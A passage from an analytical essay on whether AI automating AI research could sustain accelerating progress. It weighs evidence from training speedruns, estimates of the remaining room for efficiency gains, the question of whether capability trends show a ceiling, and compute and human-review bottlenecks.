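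METR sorted these records by where the idea came from. Ideas taken straight from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas sped it up a further 3 times, and new inventions a further 1.6 times. The field therefore already knew how to make most of the improvements to the 2024 code. A leading laboratory has presumably used most of the published ideas already, so the 1.6-fold gain may be a better guide to how much new research could speed up its training.

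However, the new ideas have not obviously taken more work to find. METR estimates that the whole contest took about 1,650 hours of human work, or roughly one person's working year. Each 1% gain took about the same amount of work while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If this held generally, improvements would not be getting harder to find. METR was surprised by the result and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. Its estimates of the hours are also weak, because they rely on interviews with two contributors and an AI judge's guesses.

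### Gains that depend on scale

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring the loss in efficiency. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature explained less than another tenfold, so together they explained a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

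Much of the rest came from innovations that help large models more than small ones. According to Byrnes, these were the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on.

In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms help only until their quality, on some scale, matches the training compute available. If compute stays at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until more chips arrive. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could then be unable to benefit from better algorithms, even if there were enormous room to improve them.

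The speedrun is a partial answer, because training became 31 times as fast while the hardware and the approximate size of the model stayed the same. Gundlach finds no clear case among the records of an algorithm that depends strongly on scale, and finds similar gains in a parallel contest for a model almost three times as large. A more serious problem may be that some of the speedrun's tricks probably work only on small models, as its founder, Keller Jordan, has acknowledged. Others carry over to large ones. The developers of Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model, adopted Muon, a method from the speedrun for adjusting a model's weights.

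Most of the 22,000-fold gain depends on scale, so it isn't evidence about a laboratory with fixed chips, but a 10- to 100-fold gain remains. Byrnes thinks the gain is smaller, with better learning algorithms improving training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the Transformer and the 2022 correction.

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much higher figure, guessing that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements, most of them small but a few as large as tenfold. Byrnes, who admits he has never trained a language model, suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains twice. Alternatively, Amodei may know of improvements that no laboratory has published.

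### Children and language models

Human learning is better evidence than past progress of how much room for improvement is left, because people learn some things from far less data than models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

This comparison exaggerates the gap. Llama 3.1 learned a great deal that no child knows, including several languages and a good part of medicine and law. Children also learn from what they see and touch, and from the replies they get when they speak. Forethought counts human experience of every kind as one data point a second, or about a billion in 30 years. By that count, Llama 3.1 still needed about 15,000 times as much data as a person.

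Developers have had little reason to close this gap, because until recently text was plentiful and chips were scarce. *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a newer contest, reverses the conditions of the speedrun by giving contestants unlimited compute but only 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child hears. These rules make different methods promising, such as very large models with strong safeguards against memorising, or ways of adjusting the weights that would be too slow for the speedrun. This supports the second premise, at least for learning from little data. The better methods would help a laboratory with a fixed number of chips only if they did not need too much extra compute.

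A stronger objection is that a child does not start from nothing, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain. Training a model has to make up for some of that. But evolution could not have passed on much knowledge directly. Forethought puts the information in the human genome at no more than about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, and the weights of a large model take up thousands of times as much space. The genome can instead hold a good way of learning and some useful starting assumptions.

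That reply supports the claim that a better learning algorithm exists, but it doesn't show how hard the algorithm is to find. Evolution needed an immense search to find it. Unlike evolution, AI researchers can reason about why a method fails and copy an idea from one design to another, but nobody knows how much this would shorten the search.

### The brain's energy use

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so 30 years of life and learning take about 5 megawatt-hours. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 31 million chip-hours to train, on chips rated at 700 watts. That is roughly 22,000 megawatt-hours, about 4,000 times what the brain uses in 30 years.

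Most of this difference probably comes from hardware, which better training methods would not change. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of 10^24 calculations. Training Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25, about 40 times as many. On these numbers, the brain uses about 100 times less energy per calculation, and only the remaining factor of 40 could reflect a better way of learning.

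Even this factor is very uncertain, because estimates of how many calculations a brain performs differ by several orders of magnitude. The two learners also ended up with different abilities. Llama 3.1 could not do the work of a human expert in most fields, so using the same methods to train a model that could do this work might take many more calculations.

### Waste in training code

Developers have sometimes overlooked large inefficiencies for years. The best example is that, until 2022, the leading laboratories made their models too large and trained them on too little text. Google DeepMind showed this with Chinchilla, which did better than its earlier model Gopher with the same training compute. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted so long because it mattered little for small models and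 finding it required training a series of very expensive ones.

Ordinary bugs also go unnoticed. In the speedrun, an AI agent found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings. The human contestants had missed this for months, although the code was public and they were competing to make it faster.

The most striking figures come from Anthropic's training-code test, where the average speed-up rose from about threefold to 52-fold in a year. Clark reports intermediate results of 16.5-fold for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 30-fold for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A skilled researcher achieves about a fourfold speed-up in a day, which leaves most of the possible speed-up undiscovered.

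Results on code that people had already worked hard to improve bear out Anthropic's warning that the 52-fold figure depends on the starting code.

AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Google DeepMind also credits it with speeding up one widely used kernel by up to 32.5% and finding a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It found a way to multiply certain small matrices in 48 steps, one fewer than the best general method since 1969.

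Later systems have made similarly modest gains on well-tuned code. In March 2026, an agent that Karpathy let work for about two days on nanochat, his program for training a small chatbot, cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. That May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described two agents that did about 10,000 training runs in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The agents in METR's cost experiment started from the 78th record of the main speedrun.

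| Starting code | AI system | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test program | Claude Mythos Preview | 52-fold |
| Karpathy's nanochat | A coding agent | 11% less time |
| Speedrun that counts steps | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2% fewer steps |
| Main speedrun, 78th record | Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% less time |
| Gemini's training | AlphaEvolve | 1% less time |

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the gain that Claude Opus 4.8 made, and described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs". These models were about as recent as the one that achieved a 52-fold improvement in Anthropic's test, so the difference in results comes far more from the starting code than from the model.

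Laboratories still have some wasteful code, because they constantly change their chips, model designs and training tasks, and each change brings new code that nobody has optimised yet. Byrnes thinks optimisation might make a hasty first version 20 times as fast, and could still yield a threefold gain many months later. An AI that optimised every new program on its first day would save a laboratory significant time. But the gain on each program is limited, and engineers would have achieved much of it later anyway.

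### Parts with a known maximum

For some parts of training, the largest possible gain is easy to calculate. While training Llama 3.1, Meta's chips ran at about 40% of their theoretical maximum speed, so perfect use would have made them 2.5 times as fast. Meta lost less than 10% of its training time to faults and other interruptions, so eliminating them would have saved less than 10% of that time. Some developers now do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which can shrink at most eightfold, to one bit.

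| Part of training | Recent level | Largest further gain |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the chips' capacity | About 40% | 2.5-fold |
| Precision of the arithmetic | 8 bits per number | 8-fold |
| Time lost to interruptions | Under 10% | 1.1-fold |
| Training data | No agreed measure | Unknown |
| Learning algorithm | No agreed measure | Unknown |

The first three gains multiply to about 22-fold. The real figure is probably much lower, because one-bit arithmetic would make learning worse and today's chips are not built to benefit fully from it. Gains of many orders of magnitude would therefore have to come almost entirely from data and learning algorithms.

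Gains from better training methods and better data have limits, since no method can learn more from a text than the text contains. But nobody can calculate where those limits are, and it is hard to tell even how much each contributed to past gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

So far, AI has succeeded most clearly in the parts with a known maximum, such as faster kernels, better scheduling and Anthropic's test program, where a computer can measure within minutes whether a change has helped. The agents in the speedruns did change the learning procedure, but they gained only a percent or two. The largest gains in the table above are therefore weak evidence that AI can find the kind of improvement that simple training methods may leave room for.

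### Forethought's estimate

Forethought has made the most explicit estimate of the total room for improvement. It estimates that after the first AI that can do all the work of AI researchers, training could eventually become between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude more efficient. At the low end, a laboratory could get as much from its chips as its original methods would get from a million times as many.

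The first step is the gap between that AI and a human. Forethought assumes that training the AI takes 10^28 calculations, compared with 10^24 for a human lifetime, and that the AI then works about as efficiently as a human expert. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, but both numbers are uncertain, so Forethought gives a range of two to six.

The second step is to estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning. Forethought lists seven ways to improve on human learning and guesses how much each would help.

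| Advantage over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data than one lifetime allows | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Study of relevant material only | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| All the best human variations in one mind | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
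| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row comes from applying the Chinchilla result to the brain. A language model uses its training compute best with about 20 tokens per weight. The brain has about 10^14 connections but gets only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, so by this standard it is far too large for the amount of data it gets. A smaller brain that lived for thousands of years might reach the same ability with much less computation. The physical constraints in the fourth row include slow signals between distant parts of the brain and connections that can adjust only to nearby activity.

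Multiplying all the low guesses gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives about 14. Forethought cuts the upper figure to 10 because 14 looks extreme and some of the rows may overlap. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the AI and a human gives the final range.

The first row is the most doubtful, because the brain may not follow a rule that researchers derived from Transformers. Without it, the other six rows still multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude, which would make the total about 5 to 15. The estimate is more sensitive to the assumption that every advantage in the table is real and worth at least a factor of three. A sceptic who rejected all seven would be left with only the gap between the AI and a human, which depends on the guess of 10^28 calculations. If developers could train the first such AI with 10^26, that gap would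 be only two orders of magnitude.

Forethought calls the estimate a massive uncertainty and gives one reason to doubt it, which is that the gains would be far larger than the best example it found, a hundredfold improvement in three years. The table is still useful because it turns a vague impression that training is crude into separate claims that researchers could investigate. The evidence for one or two further orders of magnitude is fairly good, since people learn much more than models from the same amount of data and contestants keep finding improvements even at a fixed scale. Gains beyond about six orders of magnitude depend on untested guesses.

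### From room to pace

Even with a lot of room for improvement, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating for long. Forethought's simulation assumes that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. The median starting value of r is 1.2, so r drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings. With 11 orders of magnitude of room, the middle of Forethought's range, progress would speed up until efficiency had risen about 70-fold and then slow down over the remaining nine orders. The simulation assumes a steady fall in r for convenience, but r could instead stay high until close to the limit or drop much earlier.

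The pace also depends on whether small steps lead to the better methods. Anthropic and Clark both argue that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They say AI is already good at this work. The speedrun supports their view, since METR classed the ideas behind 21-fold of its 31-fold gain as shallow or moderate. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the longer record, a few rare ideas, all found by people, account for much of the progress in large models.

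Byrnes expects another such idea. He thinks some future kind of AI will need very little compute to reach human-level ability, and that progress will be sudden once someone discovers it. He can therefore believe both that today's approach is close to its limit and that the total room for improvement is enormous. If he is right, laboratories might refine language models for years with shrinking gains and then advance very quickly. Knowing how much room remains would not help anyone predict when that would happen.

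Suppose instead that small steps are enough and that efficiency can improve a millionfold, which is at the low end of Forethought's range. That is about 20 doublings. If the first doubling takes six months and r stays constant, all 20 take about 4 years at r = 1.2, 10 years at r = 1, and about 550 years at r = 0.7.

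## Whether the evidence shows a ceiling

All of these times assume that efficiency can rise a millionfold. A ceiling, a level of efficiency that further research could not pass, might end the acceleration much earlier. Nobody has found one close to today's AI. This is weaker evidence against a nearby ceiling than it seems, because progress towards one looks almost the same as progress towards a distant ceiling until the nearby one is almost reached.

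### Four kinds of limit

Physics limits how little energy a calculation can take. An ordinary computer at room temperature must use at least 3 × 10^-21 joules to erase one bit. By Meta's figures for Llama 3.1, training took about 2 × 10^-12 joules per calculation, roughly 700 million times as much. Each calculation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, the chips would use about 700,000 times the minimum. Today's kind of transistor will probably stop improving long before it reaches that minimum. Physics limits only the supply of computation, not how capable a model can become with a given amount. The brain does expert research on 20 watts, so at least that level of capability is physically possible.

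Learning a task also takes some minimum of data and computation. For example, a learner needs about twenty yes-or-no answers to reliably identify one possibility among a million. For a few problems, computer scientists know the minimum exactly. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs can take at least 18.5 million comparisons, and a method from the 1940s never needs more than 19 million, so a better method could save very few comparisons. Nobody has derived such a minimum for training a language model. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a model reads, so the minimum amount of text for that skill must be well below what developers use, but this is little evidence about the minimum amount of compute.

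On some tasks, performance can't improve past a certain point. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no program can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. Text prediction has a limit too, because nobody can fully predict which word a writer will choose. The Chinchilla researchers estimated that even an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would have a loss of 1.69, equivalent to choosing among about five equally likely tokens. A later re-analysis of the same data put the limit at 1.82, or about six tokens. The first analysis put Chinchilla 0.25 above the limit, and the second put it 0.16 above. The distance to the limit was this uncertain even with data from hundreds of controlled training runs, which is far better evidence than anyone has about AI research as a whole.

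Finally, models might keep getting more intelligent without speeding up research any further. Suppose one idea in twenty works and researchers spend all their time testing ideas. Someone with perfect judgement would test only the idea that works and progress twenty times as fast. Greater intelligence could not reduce the number of tests below one per working idea, although it might produce ideas that each achieve more. Of the four limits, this seems the most likely to matter within a few years, because it depends on how long experiments take rather than on how good an algorithm could theoretically be. Nobody has measured where this limit lies. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that each extra ECI point now adds more to research than the last, laboratories have not reached it yet.

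### Why a curve does not show its ceiling early

An S-curve begins like exponential growth and levels off as it approaches its ceiling. In the simplest version, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling progress has used up. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is 10% slower than at the start, and at half the ceiling it is 50% slower. If the curve starts at 1 and the ceiling is C, its value at time t is

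C / (1 + (C − 1) · e^(−t))

The table compares two such curves, which start with almost exactly the same growth rate but have ceilings a hundredfold apart.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | How much higher the second curve is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2% |
| 2 | 6.95 | 7.38 | 6% |
| 3 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 19% |
| 4 | 35.5 | 54.3 | 53% |
| 5 | 60.0 | 146 | 144% |

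After three time units, both curves have grown more than sixteenfold and are only 19% apart. AI measurements are much less precise than that. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reached down to 5.3 hours, less than half the central estimate of twelve. If every measurement could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, one reading from each curve would not reliably tell them apart until about time 6.1, when the lower curve has reached 82% of its ceiling.

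A trend through many models is more reliable than any one of them, because random errors partly cancel. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A systematic error in those times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. That is still too imprecise to tell the two curves apart over the first three time units, when their average growth rates differ by only 6%.

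One bias could create an apparent bend where none exists. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the best models' horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR has not published the necessary data.

Fitting an S-curve to the data does not reliably show where the ceiling is. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the last from November 2025. The S-curve matched the data much more closely than METR's exponential did, with an average squared error of 27 instead of 340, and its midpoint was June 2025. The time horizon was then around two hours, and an S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its midpoint, so the fit implied a ceiling of about four hours.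 The actual time horizon was about twelve hours by March 2026 and about a working week by November.

The close fit was misleading partly because the two curves were fitted differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives equal weight to a doubling from one minute to two and a doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a handful of recent models determined the result. They did not offer their curve as a forecast, and they are still right on the more general point that the data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth.

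### Full benchmarks

Most benchmarks produce an S-curve even when models improve steadily, because no model can score above 100%. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem double with every generation, from 1 to 16 at the start to 16 to 1 eight generations later. The scores are 6, 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80, 89 and 94%. Progress appears to speed up until the middle and then slow almost to a stop, although the odds doubled every time. Mistakes in the answer key can flatten the curve even earlier, since a perfect model scores 95% if 5% of the official answers are wrong.

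Once models score nearly full marks on a benchmark, it can no longer measure further improvement. Anthropic gives two examples. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, scores rose from a few percent to nearly full marks in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce the results of published papers, scores rose from about 20% to nearly full marks in fifteen months. Models kept improving at longer tasks after both tests could no longer measure the improvement. METR then began to run out of tasks long enough to test them. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and in November Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

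Harder tests help, but they have to measure the same thing. Epoch AI found no acceleration on only one measure, an index built from WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fit best. In WeirdML V2, models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions. A measure can therefore miss real acceleration, or show acceleration only in the skills developers have been training.

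### The claim that no bend has appeared

The usual argument against a nearby ceiling starts from the gain in capability per doubling of training compute, which has not clearly shrunk. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points, and this relation has been close to a straight line. The gain per doubling is the relevant measure for a ceiling because the gain per extra chip already diminishes steeply even when the line is straight, as the tenth doubling takes 512 times as many extra chips as the first.

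This is real evidence, but two things weaken it. The first is that the curve's shape depends on how the scale spaces the hard tests. A different spacing can turn a slight bend into a straight line or the reverse. The same spacing problem also made METR's estimate for Anthropic so uncertain.

The second is that much of the recent progress did not come from more compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 calculations to train, including reinforcement learning, and that many took considerably less. That is at most 2.6 times what Llama 3.1 took two years earlier, and the Claude models are far more capable. These models show how much methods have improved, but not what would happen with a hundred times the compute.

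Anthropic makes a broader claim in *When AI builds itself*. It considers the possibility that its trends are S-curves, but thinks this unlikely because everything it can measure has followed the same curve: "We have not yet seen that curve bend." But growth in some of those measures will have to slow soon. Claude's success rate on open-ended coding tasks rose 50 points in six months to 76%, so it can rise by at most 24 more.

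Coding and mathematics scores would not reveal a ceiling on research judgement, if there is one. Salvaggio describes a study in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference submissions and human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but kept following approaches that had plainly failed. However, a poor result at one date doesn't establish a ceiling, since early scores on SWE-bench were also low and later rose.

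Pre-training at OpenAI did almost stop improving, but people were wrong to conclude that capabilities were levelling off. In late 2024, several news outlets reported that larger training runs were no longer bringing the expected gains, and Ge and colleagues recall that many researchers believed capabilities were reaching a plateau. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, measured before any reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 barely improved by this measure on GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

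Capability kept rising anyway, because developers had found another way to raise it, through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, a gain that came mostly from reinforcement learning. At 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, gaining those 22 points would have taken about 30 times as much compute.

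Pre-training then began to improve faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

The most likely reason for the flat stretch is that OpenAI had trouble with its larger training runs. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pre-training for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then benefited all at once from two years of accumulated research and unused computing power. Anthropic's curve, which its chief science officer published in December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), supports this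 explanation. A ceiling on pre-training should have stopped both companies, but METR's reading is that Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

If gw is right, the steep fall since February predicts the future no better than the flat stretch did, because OpenAI can catch up only once. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly due to how the losses were measured. OpenAI's test sample is small, and the company changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that chart, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI found better methods or just trained much larger models, and a very large increase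 in compute could hide shrinking returns.

The sevenfold change was also not visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use long answers, which affect those indices but not the loss. A large change in one part of training can therefore fail to show up in a general measure of capability, and a slowdown in one part could be just as hard to see.

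A curve of overall progress can look smooth because new methods take over as old ones level off. Ge and colleagues show mathematically that multiplying several S-curves, each starting later than the last, produces steep growth until the final one flattens. nostalgebraist thinks the recent record fits this pattern (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then progressed in roughly a straight line. On this view, part of what METR measured at Anthropic was a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning, which will fade unless something new replaces it. People have developed every such replacement so far, though AI could in principle do so.

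### How much a missing bend should change a forecast

Under Bayes' rule, evidence counts against a belief to the extent that it would be more surprising if the belief were true than if it were false. The absence of a bend is therefore strong evidence against a ceiling only if a ceiling would already have produced a visible bend.

Suppose someone initially sees a 20% chance of a ceiling within three years. If there is one, they expect an 80% chance that nobody would have noticed a bend yet. If there is none, they put that chance at 95%, since noise sometimes produces a false bend. In 100 such cases, 20 have a ceiling and 16 of those show no bend, while 80 have no ceiling and 76 of those show no bend. Of the 92 cases without a bend, 16 have a ceiling, so the lack of a bend lowers the estimate from 20% to about 17%.

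The evidence against a ceiling only six months away is much stronger. If such a ceiling would already have produced a noticeable bend 80% of the time, then only 4 of the 20 cases with a ceiling would show no bend, and the estimated probability of a ceiling would fall from 20% to 5%. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. A missing bend is good evidence against an imminent ceiling but not against one several years away. Adding benchmarks that measure the same skills does not help much, because they would all miss the same bend.

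Concluding from the lack of evidence that there is no limit would mean lowering the 20% to zero. The speed record for jet aircraft shows how this can be a mistake. It rose from about 1,320 km/h in 1955 to 3,330 km/h in 1965, and another decade of the same percentage growth would have brought it to 8,400 km/h. The record set in 1976 was 3,530 km/h, and it still stands. Progress stalled because faster jets were expensive and few people needed them. Physics still allowed higher speeds, since a rocket plane had flown twice as fast in 1967.

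It is equally wrong to assume that a ceiling must be close because every S-curve has one. Both curves in the table level off, so the existence of a ceiling doesn't show which one AI is on. Estimating how far away the ceiling is requires other evidence, such as how much training methods can still improve. Past forecasts are another reason not to assume the limit is near. Even Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself, acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

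### Games in which machines passed people

Some people expect AI to level off near human ability, partly because language models learn from human writing. Games offer a test of this, and machines passed the best human players in several of them years ago.

Neither chess nor Go shows any sign of a barrier to AI at human level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs have kept improving since, and METR found that Stockfish's rate of improvement has hardly changed since 2013. In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. The next year, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned the game without any human examples and beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0 after three days of training.

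In checkers, people had already come close to the ceiling. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost only a handful of games in four decades, and even a perfect opponent would have drawn many games against him. How far machines can surpass people thus depends on the game, and the level people reach has no special importance.

AlphaGo began by imitating human games but went on to surpass human players. It improved by playing against itself, much as language models now improve through reinforcement learning after pre-training. This works where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. In mathematics, AI has already solved a problem that people had failed to solve for generations. Many research decisions can't be checked this way, so success in games is weaker evidence that AI can choose good research directions than that it can write faster programs.

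Superhuman systems can also have strange weaknesses. In 2023, an amateur named Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games using a trick that another program had discovered. An AI system that does research might, on average, be far better than people and still make errors that waste an expensive training run.

### Signs of an approaching ceiling

The clearest sign of a ceiling would be gains that shrink with each doubling of effective compute, over several generations of models and at several companies. A slowdown at one company could just mean that its training runs went wrong, as OpenAI's apparently did. Outsiders can't currently check for this pattern because developers no longer publish how much compute their models use.

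Another sign of a ceiling would be that the best models from different developers became hard to tell apart on tests that still had plenty of unsolved problems. Near a ceiling, a company that spent ten times as much as its rival would get nearly the same model. Something similar has already happened in chess, where the top programs draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers make them begin from unbalanced ones.

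Falling costs could hide a ceiling on capability. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the ceiling were hard, algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating while capability stood still. Each new model would be cheaper than the last but unable to do anything new. A company that reported only its efficiency gains might then appear to be undergoing an intelligence explosion.

A shortage of chips or data can produce the same flat curve as a ceiling. To tell which it faces, a laboratory could give some of its research teams much more of whatever seems scarce. If those teams speed up, the cause is a shortage that money might fix. If they don't, either the laboratory added the wrong input or the method is close to its limit. A new method would settle the question, as reinforcement learning did in 2024, but laboratories can't plan when they will find one.

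By December 2026, public data showed none of these signs clearly. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the loss was falling at both companies that had published it. A slowdown could still come quickly. If the time horizon follows an S-curve of the kind in the table, its growth rate will be 50% below the original value about eleven months after it is 10% below, a drop that would be hard to detect.

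## How compute, data and human judgement could slow the loop

Progress can also slow far below any ceiling, because every development cycle includes some work that AI does not speed up. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with many processors, gives the size of the effect. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

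1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 of them ten times as fast. Those 90 hours shrink to 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 hours and is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so the speedup can't exceed 10 times.

Anthropic's backlog in human code review shows how human judgement can slow the loop. Its staff also now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Suppose a change to the code used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If Claude writes it in one hour, the total drops from ten hours to three. Halving the review time as well would reduce the total to two hours, the same as if Claude wrote the code instantly and review still took two hours.

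The tenfold limit holds only as long as people have to do a tenth of the work. Tadepalli uses the task lengths in METR's tests to estimate how fast that share is shrinking. Each time the time horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. On Tadepalli's central figures, doubling the total research effort shrinks the human share by a factor of 2.5. This raises the limit on what research could achieve with unlimited AI labour about elevenfold, and a twofold rise would be enough to keep progress accelerating. In the simulations, the human share was the only obstacle to self-sustaining acceleration in 7% of cases, while slow efficiency gains were the only obstacle in 37%.

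These figures assume that a task is hard for AI only because it is long. People may keep doing some short tasks too, such as deciding whether a new model is safe enough to use. But the calculation shows why it matters whether better models ease a given bottleneck. If they don't, the bottleneck eventually stops self-sustaining acceleration. If they do, progress may still accelerate, but more slowly.

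### Experiment compute

AI labour can't replace experiments completely, because researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Economists describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, it reads:

pace of research = (½ · compute^ρ + ½ · labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute here means experiment compute, and labour and compute both start at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/elasticity, where the elasticity measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company would raise its ratio of labour to compute if labour became 1% cheaper relative to compute.

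If compute stays at 1 while AI labour grows, the pace can approach a limit that depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the labour term is ½ divided by the amount of labour. That term approaches zero as labour grows, so the pace approaches 1/½, or 2. At an elasticity of 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the limit is 2^4, or 16. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour, which has no limit.

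| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The bottom three rows barely differ at ten times the labour. Ten times is roughly the highest estimate of what AI had added at Anthropic by October 2026, so a laboratory could speed up about as expected and still not know whether its limit was 16 or 1,000.

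A limit on the pace of research also slows progress more over time, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose a laboratory has been doubling its efficiency every six months, and each doubling makes further progress twice as hard. Suppose also that even unlimited AI labour can make its research at most 16 times as fast. With that speed-up, efficiency rises sixteenfold in about eight months, instead of the two years it would have taken at the old rate. By then, efficiency is growing only as fast as it did before the speed-up, and its growth rate keeps falling.

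Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when AI labour could sustain acceleration with fixed compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the returns to research, r, only have to exceed 1, as in the simple model. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in the formula. That threshold is about 1.8 with Ryan Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, and 3 with the weight of a third that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If the elasticity is below 1, acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers alone would then already produce an explosion.

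### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, this would suggest that compute can easily replace labour.

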